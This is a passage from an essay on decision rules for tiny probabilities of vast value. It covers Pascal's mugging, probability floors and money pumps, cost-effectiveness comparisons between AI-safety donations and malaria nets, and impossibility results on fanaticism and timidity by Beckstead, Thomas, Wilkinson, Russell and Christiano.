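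Some supporters had told Karnofsky that the Singularity Institute was worth funding at even a tiny probability of success. He called this a form of Pascal's mugging, and noted that the most prominent people at the Institute also rejected the argument. Muehlhauser read a draft of the criticism and largely accepted it, saying that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or ones the Institute had failed to answer clearly in writing. Karnofsky still considered reducing existential risk a fairly promising cause, and advised donors who cared about it to put their money aside until better organisations existed.

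### What had changed by 2016

In January 2014 Karnofsky discussed the subject in person with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. He said that he was interested in global catastrophic risks but doubted that extinction should be treated as sharply different from other catastrophes (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky 2014, *Conversation on existential risk*). In 2016 Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell's research into riskier giving, made the risks of advanced AI a priority.

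Karnofsky (2016) explained why in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*. He had once guessed that AI experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned but hadn't bothered to explain them, and he had thought the difference between tools and agents might be such a reason. He concluded that the experts had no such reasons after he got to know AI researchers better, saw how people received *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI, and heard reports from a safety conference in Puerto Rico.

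So Karnofsky mainly changed his estimate of the probability, since GiveWell had called the stakes enormous six years earlier. He no longer believed that well-informed people had already answered the worry. In the shrinkage formula this reduces the error e, because AI researchers outside the Institute were a fairly independent check on its claims. They checked whether the problem was real, but a grant-maker also has to know whether its money will help.

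A longer document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (Karnofsky, 2016), lists two other changes. Karnofsky now thought better of the ideas and people of effective altruism, and he had revised his view of how much metrics and feedback loops matter when judging a project. His better opinion of the people is a reason to raise D, although it came from his own impressions rather than measured results. But a funder who asks for less feedback accepts larger errors, so the formula would call for more shrinkage.

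In global health, GiveWell multiplies its estimate of the benefits of deworming by 0.13, because the estimate depends almost entirely on follow-ups to a single experiment. In early 2026 titotal looked for similar corrections elsewhere in effective altruism and found hardly any discussion of the optimiser's curse outside GiveWell. AI safety has no comparable trials, so to estimate e a funder would need a record of the results promised for past projects and the results achieved. A funder could collect some of this, such as whether a company adopted a method that a grant paid for. It is much harder to find out whether the method then made a catastrophe less likely, and the claimed leverage depends on that.

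## 2014 to 2023: rules for ignoring small probabilities

To shrink an estimate properly, a planner has to know how much projects actually differ and how large the errors in the estimates are, and nobody has good figures for either in AI safety. A probability floor requires only one number, the probability below which the planner ignores a possibility. Nicolaus Bernoulli, Buffon and Condorcet all proposed such floors in the eighteenth century, and two philosophers revived the idea in the 2010s.

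Nicholas Smith defended ignoring small enough probabilities in his 2014 paper *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*. He wanted to put a value on the Pasadena game, a relative of the St Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n dollars when n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n dollars when n is even. The possible results add 1, −½, ⅓, −¼ and so on to the expected value. In that order the terms sum to about 0.69, but reordering them can give any sum, so the game has no definite expected value. Ignoring outcomes below a probability floor leaves a finite number of terms, whose sum is the same in any order.

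Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, a doctoral thesis on these rules, explains that Smith's proposal was modest. Smith thought that rational people may use a floor but don't have to. They can set it differently in different situations, and in a gamble with a limited number of outcomes they can set it below the probability of every outcome, so that it has no effect. Someone who does that gets no help against Bostrom's mugger, whose offer has only a few possible outcomes.

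Bradley Monton went further in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, the 2019 paper that revived Bernoulli's advice, and argued that rational people must ignore very small chances. He set his own threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion, because he treats 50 tails in a row from a fair coin as something that won't happen. That is 200 billion times lower than Buffon's 1 in 10,000. Monton thinks each person may choose a threshold within reason, though he says that one half would be irrational and an astronomically small number would be unreasonable. Kosonen finds this freedom easier to accept when people are spending their own money than when they are asking which outcomes are better for the world.

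Monton admitted that he did not yet have a "perfectly rational, reasonable decision theory" to offer. Kosonen looked for one by asking exactly what a person should ignore.

### Outcomes, states and tails

Under outcome discounting, a person drops every outcome whose probability is below the floor and scales up the remaining probabilities until they add to 100 percent. A free ticket with a tiny chance of winning $1 million is then worth no more than no ticket. Letting the dropped outcomes break ties is an easy repair, but it doesn't always work. In the table, the floor is 3 percent, which is far too high for real use but keeps the arithmetic simple.

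| Prospect | 49% chance | 1% chance | 1% chance | 49% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

B never pays less than A and sometimes pays $90 more, so nobody should choose A. But a person using the rule chooses A, because A has a 1 percent chance of paying $100 and B has a 2 percent chance, and the person ignores the $100 prize in both. A then has 50 chances in 99 of paying $10 and is worth $5.05, while B has 49 chances in 98 and is worth $5.00.

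State discounting avoids this mistake. A state is a way the world might turn out, such as the number a machine draws, and an outcome is what the person gets as a result. The person compares two prospects state by state and drops the improbable states from both. Here that removes the two middle columns, so A and B tie, and B wins on the tie-breaker.

This rule goes wrong when there are three prospects. Suppose a machine draws a number from 1 to 100. A person comparing two of the prospects treats numbers that give the same pair of prizes as one state, then ignores any state with a chance below 2 percent.

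| Prospect | Number 1 | Number 2 | Numbers 3 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| C | $1,000 | $1 | $1 |

Between A and B, numbers 1 and 2 form one state with a 2 percent chance, which is just large enough to count. A is then worth $20, so the person prefers it to B. Between B and C, C is better only on number 1, whose chance is too small to count, so the person prefers B, worth $10, to C, worth $1. Between C and A, numbers 1 and 2 are separate states because C pays different prizes for them. The person ignores both and prefers C, which pays $1, to A, which pays nothing.

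So the person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Gustafsson (2022) explains how someone with such preferences can lose money. Someone who starts with A will swap it for C, swap C for B, and then pay a small sum to get A back. A trader can repeat these swaps until the person's money runs out, so philosophers call them a money pump. Comparing all three prospects at once stops the cycle, because B then comes out best. But A beats B when they are the only options, so adding C reverses the choice between A and B.

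Under tail discounting, the person lines up the possible results from worst to best and trims a slice as large as the floor from each end. With a 3 percent floor, the first pair of prospects looks like this:

| Result | A, before | A, after trimming | B, before | B, after trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 49% | 46% | 49% | 46% |
| $10 | 50% | 48% | 49% | 48% |
| $100 | 1% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

After trimming, A and B are identical, so the tie-break favors B, whose full expected value is $6.90 against $6.00 for A. Kosonen considers this a more plausible version of the rule, but it doesn't always stop the mugger. If someone thinks they have a 1 percent chance of going to heaven, and heaven is better than a thousand quadrillion happy days, then the mugger's prize is not in the tail and its tiny probability counts in full.

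### Splitting and merging

Anyone who uses a floor on outcomes or states also has to decide what counts as one outcome or one state. Suppose the risk of human extinction this century is 10 percent, spread roughly evenly over time. The risk for the hour from 13:00 to 14:00 on 4 January 2055 is about 1 in 9 million, so someone with Buffon's or Condorcet's floor could ignore the whole risk one hour at a time. Monton's floor is lower, so the pieces would have to be smaller, but there is no limit to how finely a risk can be divided.

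One natural answer is to treat two outcomes as the same when they are equally good. But extinction on 16 February is slightly better than extinction on 15 February, because everyone gets another day, so this still leaves many separate outcomes. Tail discounting does better, because dividing an outcome into smaller pieces doesn't change the order of outcomes from worst to best.

The opposite method is to merge small risks until their combined probability is too large to ignore. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies it to seatbelts. Driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, or about two in a billion per mile. A driver who ignores probabilities below a floor between those figures would wear a seatbelt when considering the journey as a whole, but not when considering each mile separately. The essay recommends judging the habit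 of wearing a seatbelt instead. The lifetime risk of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100, which is above any sensible floor.

Merging can also bring back the long shots that the floor was supposed to exclude. Suppose the floor is one in a million, and someone can give up one certain unit of value for a ticket with one chance in 1.5 million of yielding ten million units and one chance in 1.5 million of yielding a single unit. Each chance is below the floor, so neither counts separately. Merged, they become a 1.3-in-a-million chance of about five million units on average, which is above the floor and worth about 6.7 units, more than the certain one. The essay's author would therefore merge only payoffs of similar size, for example within a factor of ten of each other.

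This is sensible, but it adds another number for the person to choose. The author also concedes that the rule fails on a gamble with two million equally likely payoffs, each a hundred times larger than the one before. None of them can merge, so the person ignores them all. The author replies that expected value does no better here, because the average is far from most of the payoffs.

Planners can split or merge scenarios without noticing, and this can change which ones they ignore. Suppose a planner ignores scenarios with less than a 1 percent chance and gives full automation of AI research by the end of 2027 a 3 percent chance. The planner would consider this as a single scenario but ignore it after splitting it into four, one for each of four companies equally likely to get there first, because each would have only a 0.75 percent chance.

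### Paying for what one already has

Tail discounting doesn't produce cycles, but Kosonen shows that people who use it are vulnerable to a different money pump. Suppose the floor is 1 percent, and a person has a 98 percent chance of $1 and a 2 percent chance of a coin flip that either wins $1 or loses $1 million. Overall, the person has a 99 percent chance of winning $1 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million. Trimming removes the loss, so the person values the prospect at $1.

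An exploiter now offers to replace the prospect with an identical one that pays half a cent less whatever happens. If the person refuses and ends up facing the coin flip, the exploiter will let them exchange it for $0. The person knows they would accept, since nobody wants even odds of losing $1 million for the sake of $1. Refusing therefore means a 98 percent chance of $1 and a 2 percent chance of nothing. After trimming, that is worth 99 cents, so the person takes the copy, which is worth 99.5 cents.

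They could have kept the original prospect for free by turning down both offers. They have also paid to give up a chance of escaping the coin flip.

One way to avoid this problem is to plan in advance to refuse both offers and stick to the plan. But if the coin flip comes up, the person must go through with it even though they could walk away at no cost, and Kosonen thinks no reasonable view recommends that. The calculation would be the same if the loss were a billion dollars instead of a million.

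This pump extracts only tiny sums if the floor is low. The most the victim will pay is roughly the floor multiplied by the prize, so at Monton's floor a $1 prize would cost them about one two-quadrillionth of a dollar. The more serious problem is that someone who uses a floor will risk any loss, however terrible, for a trivial gain if the probability of the loss is below the floor.

Another money pump uses two tickets. The first has a chance of winning exactly equal to the floor, and the second has a 99.9999 percent chance of turning into the first. The second ticket's overall chance of winning is just below the floor, so its owner considers it worthless and will pay to exchange it for the first, even though it would have turned into the first in all but one case in a million. To avoid such sudden drops in value, Monton discounts probabilities more heavily as they approach the floor, so that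 a chance just above it is worth almost nothing.

Kosonen notes that people who reject floors are also open to money pumps in cases with infinitely many outcomes, if they maximise expected utility with no ceiling on value.

### Malaria nets against extinction

Bostrom's case for reducing extinction risk combined a tiny chance of making the difference (D) with enormous stakes (V). A rule that ignores probabilities below some floor seems to defeat this argument. *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen 2023) examines whether it does.

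By Toby Ord's 2020 estimates, the risks themselves are not too small to count. He put the chance of existential catastrophe in the next century at 1 in 6 overall and 1 in 10 from AI, both above any threshold anyone has proposed for ignoring a probability. Tail discounting wouldn't exclude extinction even if it were improbable, because extinction is somewhere in the middle of the range of outcomes. There is a fair chance that the future will be better than extinction, and a fair chance that it will contain so much suffering that it is worse.

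Another argument is that a floor leaves too few future lives at stake, because someone applying it may ignore space settlement and minds that run on computers as too improbable. Kosonen therefore worked out how many lives are needed. She imagined a donor called Shivani with $10,000 to give. Malaria nets save a life for a little over $4,000, so the money would save about 2.5 lives. For AI, she followed the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill in assuming that the risk of a catastrophe as bad as extinction is 0.1 percent over the next century, which they considered very conservative, and that $1 billion spent on AI safety would remove 1 percent of that risk.

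On these assumptions, $1 billion cuts the risk by 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. Shivani's $10,000 is a hundred-thousandth of $1 billion, so it cuts the risk by 1 in 10 billion. For it to match the nets, 2.5 × 10 billion, or 25 billion, future lives must be at stake.

If the population stays at 11 billion and people live for 80 years, about 137.5 million people are born each year, so 25 billion births take 182 years. Kosonen counts only lives that begin more than a century from now. If the risk of extinction is the same every year, an expected 25 billion such lives requires humanity's expected future to be at least 265 years. That means an extinction risk of no more than about 0.38 percent a year, or nearly a third per century. She made the same calculation for two other causes.

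| Use of $10,000 | Cut in extinction risk this century | Future lives needed to match nets | Expected future needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid detection | 1 in 33,000 trillion | 83,000 trillion | 600 million years |
| Pandemic prevention | 1 in 50 trillion | 125 trillion | 900,000 years |
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 25 billion | 265 years |

Kosonen cites an estimate that a species facing only natural risks would last at least 87,000 years on average. That gives 12 trillion lives on Earth without space settlement. Shivani's gift to AI safety would then save an expected 1,200 lives, about 480 times as many as the nets.

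A risk of 0.1 percent is low compared with published estimates. In a 2018 survey of AI experts, the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI at any date was 5 percent, and Ord's estimate for the century was 10 percent. The next table raises the risk but keeps Kosonen's other assumptions. For any newer estimate, the number of lives needed is 25 million divided by the risk.

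| AI risk this century | Cut from $10,000 | Lives needed to match nets | Years of births |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion | 25 billion | 182 |
| 1% | 1 in 1 billion | 2.5 billion | 18 |
| 5% | 1 in 200 million | 500 million | 3.6 |
| 10% | 1 in 100 million | 250 million | 1.8 |

If the risk is 5 percent, the case for reducing it doesn't depend on counting future generations. About 8 billion people are alive now, so cutting the risk by 1 in 200 million saves 40 of them in expectation. Counting only people alive now, reducing the risk does more good than the nets once the risk is above about 0.3 percent. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) used an economic model and found that, in most of the cases it considered, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year could be justified even if future generations counted for nothing.

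However, a higher risk doesn't make the far future a stronger reason to act. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) argues that pessimism about the risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it. In the simplest model, the risk is the same in every century, and removing a fraction of this century's risk is worth that fraction of one century of human life. Shivani's gift removes a ten-millionth of the AI risk. If AI were the only danger, that would be worth about 1,375 lives whether the risk was 0.1 percent or 10 percent, because a higher risk increases the gift's effect and shortens the expected future by the same factor. The stakes become astronomical only if humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period that will end.

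The least certain part of Kosonen's calculation is the assumption that $1 billion would remove 1 percent of the risk. Greaves and MacAskill thought this figure plausible, but nobody has measured it. If the true figure were a hundred times lower, Shivani would need 2.5 trillion future lives, which is still fewer than 12 trillion. But if the money made a catastrophe more likely, a larger future population would make the gift worse.

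### One donor or everyone

The remaining argument applies the floor to P × D, the probability that the donor makes the difference. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen calls it the strongest of the three. Shivani faces three states:

| | Catastrophe either way | Her gift decides | No catastrophe either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | about 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion | about 99.9% |
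| She gives | catastrophe | no catastrophe | no catastrophe |
| She does nothing | catastrophe | catastrophe | no catastrophe |

If she ignores the middle column, her gift to AI safety does nothing, and she should buy malaria nets.

Whether she should ignore it depends almost entirely on which probability threshold she uses. The table gives the smallest donation whose effect would count, if Kosonen's assumptions hold and the effect is proportional to the amount donated.

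| Floor | Smallest gift that counts, AI risk 0.1% | Smallest gift that counts, AI risk 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Monton, 1 in 2 quadrillion | 5 cents | a tenth of a cent |
| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | $691 million | $14 million |
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | $200 million |

So Monton's floor gives no reason to object to ordinary gifts to AI safety. Objecting because the probabilities are too small would require a floor closer to those of the eighteenth century.

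Kosonen replies with a case in which such a floor leads to disaster. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and many defence systems could each try to stop it at a small cost, though each would probably fail. Suppose there are a million of them, each with a 1 in 200,000 chance of hitting the asteroid. If all of them fire, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99 percent. But an operator who uses Buffon's floor treats 1 in 200,000 as zero and doesn't fire, to save the cost. If every operator reasons this way, the asteroid hits.

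To avoid this, people who use a floor have to consider what everyone can achieve together. But the people who fund AI safety can together achieve a lot more than Shivani can alone. By the conservative figures, $1 billion cuts the risk by 1 in 100,000, which is above Condorcet's floor but below Buffon's. If the risk is 5 percent, the same money cuts it by 1 in 2,000, which is above both. Kosonen concludes that the argument fails either way, because the group's chance is large enough to matter if people may count it, and a rule that forbids counting it isn't credible, since it lets the asteroid hit.

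Considering the group's chance of success doesn't mean people should pay Pascal's mugger. If a googolplex people all pay the same mugger, their chance of a reward is no better than one person's, because the mugger either has magic powers or doesn't. The asteroid defences are different because each can succeed when the others fail. AI safety projects are probably somewhere in between. Projects that rely on the same assumption about how advanced systems will work will all fail if it is wrong, so adding up their individual chances would exaggerate what they can do together.

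Kosonen's paper is a Global Priorities Institute working paper. A commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum summary of it objected that people who care only about outcomes have no reason to consider the group's chance, because they compare the likely results of their own options, and other people's choices aren't among those options. Kosonen mentions some possible justifications for considering it. One is to follow whichever rule would have the best results if everyone accepted it, but the commenter replied that nobody gets to choose what everyone else accepts. Another is evidential decision theory, in which a person treats their own choice as evidence of what similar people will do. The commenter found that plausible but doubted that it would make enough difference unless it also included similar people across a vast multiverse.

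A commenter on *Some thoughts on fanaticism* made a related point about seatbelts. Drivers who talk themselves out of wearing one today will probably do so again tomorrow, so it makes sense for them to add up their own risks. A donor has much less influence over what the rest of humanity spends on preventing extinction.

The objection seems right, but it counts against the floor more than against Kosonen. Someone who cares only about outcomes, uses Buffon's floor and refuses to count the group's chance has to let the asteroid strike. Someone who multiplies small chances by the stakes instead of ignoring them does not. Even if the other 999,999 systems have already fired, the last one still has about a 1 in 30 million chance of being the only one to hit, so firing it saves an expected 270 or so of the 8 billion lives at stake.

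### Risks that people already guard against

In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Gregory Lewis uses ordinary safety work to argue that the floor below which probabilities are ignored should be no higher than about one in a million. Besides aircraft engines and asteroids, he points to buildings, of which perhaps one in a million or fewer collapse each year. A careless inspection hardly ever leads to a collapse, yet people admire careful inspectors and don't think of them as victims of Pascal's mugging. He also points to voting. The chance of casting the deciding vote is between 1/n and 10/n, where n is the number of voters, so in an election with more than ten million voters it is below one in a million. Anyone with a floor at that level could not justify voting by the good it might do the country.

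Lewis allows that people may be too cautious about some of these risks. His examples are strong evidence against Buffon's threshold, which would make most safety inspections pointless, but they have little bearing on Monton's. They also involve fairly small sacrifices. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* points out that helmets and seatbelts require almost no sacrifice, so people's use of them doesn't show that anyone should give up a great deal for a one-in-a-million chance.

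Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, surveyed the views on such gambles and found all of them controversial. Some undermine the usual arguments for work on the long-term future, but it is hard to find one that does this without also undermining the case for seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. He thought it naive to say that preventing extinction should come before everything else even at a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of success, and also naive to call the people who work on it victims of Pascal's mugging.

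Another argument for floors is that people can't estimate tiny probabilities. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* defends a rule of this kind, which the research organisation included in a tool that helps donors divide their money between causes. A reader of Kosonen's interview recalled believing as a child that accidentally breaking an atom would cause a nuclear explosion. Without a habit of ignoring very small chances, the reader would have put a lot of effort into not moving. This argument suits guesses better than known odds, such as the chance of 50 tails in a row, which anyone can calculate exactly.

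For AI safety, a low probability floor would matter most after the best projects have all the money they can use. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* uses estimates of 10²⁴ future people and about $4,000 to save a life with malaria nets. By expected value, any project that cuts the risk of extinction by 1 in 10²⁴ for $4,000 is then at least as good as the nets, so donors would have to keep funding weaker projects until they reached that point. The paper favors stopping much earlier. If an independent researcher's work might cut the risk by 1 in 10²⁰, it favors treating that chance as zero and giving the money to a charity that helps people now.

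## 2020 to 2025: proofs that every limit on small probabilities has a cost

Each of Kosonen's money pumps works against only one way of ignoring small probabilities, so a cleverer rule might avoid them all. From 2020 onwards, philosophers proved results that cover whole families of rules, including rules that nobody has proposed yet. Most of the proofs take a few principles that seem hard to deny and show that no rule can satisfy all of them. Some of the results count against limits on small probabilities, and others against having no limit.

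### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas imagine someone on their deathbed who receives a ticket from God for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years but works with a probability of only 99.9 percent. The person accepts, and the devil keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. The person makes 50,000 trades in all.

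| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 6,905 | 10⁶⁹⁰⁵ | 0.1% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |

Each trade looks excellent, because ten times as much life is surely worth a 0.1 percent lower chance of getting it. But someone who makes every trade gives up a certain year of life and will almost certainly die that night.

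The general result follows from the same chain. Suppose a rule is not timid, so that a large enough increase in the payoff can always make up for a slight loss of probability. Then a chain of trades can start from any sure good, with each trade giving up a little probability for a better payoff. If each trade cuts the current probability by 0.1 percent, it takes about 13,800 trades to reach one in a million and about 230,000 to reach one in 10¹⁰⁰. The rule ranks every prospect in the chain above the one before it. If the rule is transitive, meaning that A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, then the last prospect is better than the first, and the rule is fanatical. So every rule for ranking gambles is timid, fanatical or intransitive.

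Yudkowsky had published much the same puzzle in 2009. The LessWrong wiki entry *Lifespan Dilemma*, by steven0461 and Yudkowsky, credits the underlying argument to Wei Dai. An agent will probably live for 10 to the power 10¹⁰ years, but can swap this for a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of living unimaginably longer. Most people would refuse if offered this as a single trade. But if the exchange is split into a long enough series of small trades, each one looks attractive. According to the entry, the only ways to avoid this seem to be putting a ceiling on utility or giving up expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas's proof is more general because it doesn't assume expected utility.

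### What a timid rule has to accept

Someone who follows a timid rule turns down at least one of the devil's trades. Beckstead and Thomas argue that the rule also commits them to much stranger choices. Suppose someone's utility has a ceiling, and ten billion extra years of happy life would bring them very close to it. They have to choose between two bets on a fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
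| Bet A | 10¹⁰ happy years | 1 hour of misery |
| Bet B | 10⁸⁰ happy years | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

If they are close enough to the ceiling, the extra years in bet B add less value than the extra second of misery takes away, so they choose A. This choice involves no small probabilities, since each side of the coin has a 50 percent chance.

Tail discounting, which ignores the most extreme results at each end, gives the sensible answer here because neither side of a coin is in the tail. But it ranks a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives no higher than a chance of creating one life if the first chance is just below the threshold and the second is a trillionth of a percent above it.

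A ceiling on value can also make a long shot the better choice. Suppose historians in a utopia are almost certain that the past was good too, but can't rule out a conspiracy that hid its horrors. The citizens can choose an action that modestly benefits everybody alive if the past was good, or one that benefits only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. Further benefits add very little value if the past was good, because the world's total is then already near the ceiling, but they can add much more if the past was terrible. Benefiting the few can therefore be the better choice, even though the conspiracy is very unlikely.

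Wilkinson argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism faces a dilemma. Suppose a rule ranks some sure good above a tiny chance of any prize, however large. If the rule would rank such a gamble above a smaller sure good, its ranking changes when all the values are multiplied by the same number. That is odd, because the structure of the choice is the same, and on Wilkinson's view the unit of value is arbitrary. If the rule instead ranks every sure good, however small, above any such gamble, then somewhere between the tiny probability and certainty there are two probabilities, arbitrarily close together, where the rule ranks the most trivial gain at the higher one at least as high as an astronomical gain at the lower one.

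People who accept a ceiling for independent reasons can also accept the change of scale, since a ceiling means that large quantities count for less. The dilemma is harder for someone who thinks every life counts equally but still wants to refuse the gamble.

### Distant galaxies and ancient Egypt

It seems obvious that a choice shouldn't depend on events that it can't affect. Timid rules break this principle. In a case that Beckstead and Thomas describe, the choice is between a decent chance of creating a vast number of happy lives and a much smaller chance of creating a few. Whichever option someone takes, a galaxy beyond their reach may also contain some lives. With illustrative numbers:

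| | 10% chance | 0.1% chance | 89.9% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 creates | 1 trillion lives | 0 | 0 |
| Option 2 creates | 0 | 1,000 lives | 0 |
| The distant galaxy has | 1,000 lives | 0 | 0 |
| Total with option 1 | 1 trillion and 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total with option 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Option 1 is clearly better if we consider only what the options create. But if we count everyone in the universe, the choice is between a 10 percent chance of about a trillion lives and a 10.1 percent chance of 1,000. A rule is timid if, in some such case, no increase in the payoff makes up for the slightly lower probability. It then ranks option 1 no higher than option 2, because of people whom nobody here can help or harm.

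In that example, the distant lives exist in exactly those cases where option 1 succeeds. Wilkinson showed that the problem remains even when the distant events are unrelated to the gamble. The argument adapts an old objection in population ethics, that what we should do today can't depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

The argument needs one principle, stochastic dominance, which says that one option is better than another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level. Suppose someone can have one unit of value for certain or a 1 percent chance of 10,000 units, and follows a rule that favors the sure unit. Neither option dominates the other, because the sure unit has the better chance of reaching one unit and the gamble has the better chance of reaching 10,000.

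Now suppose they count all the value in history and are very unsure how much there was in ancient Egypt. Their uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with much fatter tails than a normal distribution. It is centred on zero, with half the probability between −100 and 100. The table gives the chance that the grand total reaches various levels.

| Total value of at least | With the sure unit | With the gamble |
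|---|---|---|
| −100 | 75.16% | 75.25% |
| 0 | 50.32% | 50.50% |
| 100 | 25.16% | 25.75% |
| 1,000 | 3.18% | 4.14% |

The gamble is ahead at every level, including those not in the table, so by stochastic dominance it is the better choice. The sure unit shifts a very spread-out curve by one, which makes little difference at any level, while the gamble moves 1 percent of the curve a long way up. The same is true of a one-in-a-million chance if the prize is large enough and the uncertainty about Egypt is 10,000 times wider.

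So this person should refuse the gamble if they know what happened in Egypt and accept it if they don't. Wilkinson also considers the Indus Valley civilisation, about which archaeologists know even less. Suppose years of digging would reveal exactly how much value there was. The person knows in advance that they would refuse the gamble whatever the answer, yet they must accept it until they do the digging. Wilkinson thinks this is more absurd than fanaticism.

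Wilkinson admits that we may know enough about Egypt to avoid the problem, but it could also arise from uncertainty about the whole universe. Wilkinson cites earlier work by Tarsney arguing that reasonable people are so unsure how many inhabited planets exist that stochastic dominance alone requires them to accept many gambles at odds of one in a billion, and probably at much longer odds.

This reply helps the fanatic less than it may seem to. If ordinary uncertainty recommends such gambles, people who reject fanaticism will act much like fanatics at those odds. But Wilkinson's proof shows only that, for any given gamble, some background uncertainty would have this effect. For a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰, that uncertainty would have to be absurdly wide.

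### The same principles against fanaticism

In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) found that the principles behind the galaxy and Indus Valley arguments, in their general form, contradict fanaticism or stochastic dominance.

The galaxy argument relies on separability, the principle that if one option is better than another, it stays better when the same distant prospect is added to both. Lottery W is a St Petersburg game that creates two happy lives if the first heads comes on the first toss, four if it comes on the second, eight if it comes on the third, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same chances but always create one life fewer (one, three, seven and so on). W is clearly better than either. By separability, having W both here and in a distant galaxy is better than having X here and Y there.

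But one extra coin flip can link the outcomes of X and Y to W. If the coin lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many as W. If it lands tails, the two numbers swap. X and Y each still have a half chance of one life, a quarter chance of three and so on, as required. The totals are as follows.

| First heads on toss | W | X and Y, in some order | X + Y | W + W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
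| 1 | 2 | 1 and 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 and 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 and 15 | 16 | 16 |

The two combinations always create the same number of lives, so neither can be better. Anyone who accepts stochastic dominance and thinks that only the number of happy lives matters must therefore give up separability, which means that what happens in distant galaxies sometimes matters even for a fanatic.

Russell notes that a weaker principle, which covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes, avoids the contradiction and still leads to fanaticism. But the weaker principle is harder to justify, because the idea that distant events are irrelevant supports the full version, which is false if only numbers matter. Another option is to give each galaxy its own ceiling on value. This preserves separability, but a very good future in one galaxy might then be unable to make up for a loss in another.

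The Indus Valley argument relies on the principle that if someone knows they wouldn't judge A better than B whatever they learned, then A isn't better than B now. Russell shows that fanatics themselves break this principle. A fanatic can construct something like the St Petersburg game, with prizes that grow so fast that the game is better than any prize it could pay. Let X and Y be two separate games of this kind, with Y's prizes a little higher, so that Y is better than X. If the fanatic learned what Y will pay, it would be some finite prize, and they would judge the unplayed X better than that. The fanatic therefore judges Y better than X now, while knowing that they would judge X better whatever they learned about Y's prize.

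So Wilkinson's premises can't all be true, because they imply fanaticism, and fanaticism contradicts one of them. Russell again finds a weaker principle for finite cases that is consistent with fanaticism. With further assumptions, this principle establishes fanaticism about very good outcomes or about very bad ones, but it doesn't settle which. Russell concludes that every remaining view is strange and that it would be premature to be confident in any of them. That seems fair. The absurdities of timid rules are a weaker reason for accepting fanaticism than Wilkinson thought, because fanaticism has some of the same absurdities.

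### A lottery better than itself

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, found a shorter contradiction that doesn't mention galaxies or assume transitivity. He assumed an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last, such as outcomes worth 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. A lottery gives the outcome worth 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, 9 with probability 1/16, and so on.

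Now replace every prize with a coin toss between nothing and the next prize up. Instead of 0, the winner gets an even chance of 1. Instead of 1, they get an even chance of 3, and instead of 3, an even chance of 9. Every one of these swaps is an improvement, so the new lottery ought to be better. But its chance of paying nothing is

½ × ½ + ¼ × ½ + ⅛ × ½ + … = ½

It pays 1 with probability ½ × ½ = ¼, 3 with probability ¼ × ½ = ⅛, and so on. These are the payoffs and probabilities of the original lottery, so the original lottery would have to be better than itself.

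Christiano thought that by far the easiest way out was to deny that outcomes can keep getting better in this way, as a ceiling on value does. He also noted that whether outcomes can keep getting better depends on what people care about, so it isn't clear that they can simply decide to deny it. Others replied that the problem was the infinite lottery. They argued that someone could keep unlimited values if they believed very good outcomes were improbable enough to keep the expected value finite, which the leverage penalty was meant to ensure. Christiano answered that our actual uncertainty about how many happy people there will be looks just like a St Petersburg game, and that anyone who denies this must be extremely confident that the universe has no room for enormous populations.

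### The pull of infinite payoffs

Infinite prizes make fanaticism harder to accept. A fanatic prefers a one-in-a-trillion chance of some very long finite life to a hundred good years for sure. An infinite life is better still, so they also prefer the same chance of an infinite life to the hundred years. The argument works for any sure finite good and any probability above zero, so fanatics rank the slightest chance of an infinite payoff above every finite good.

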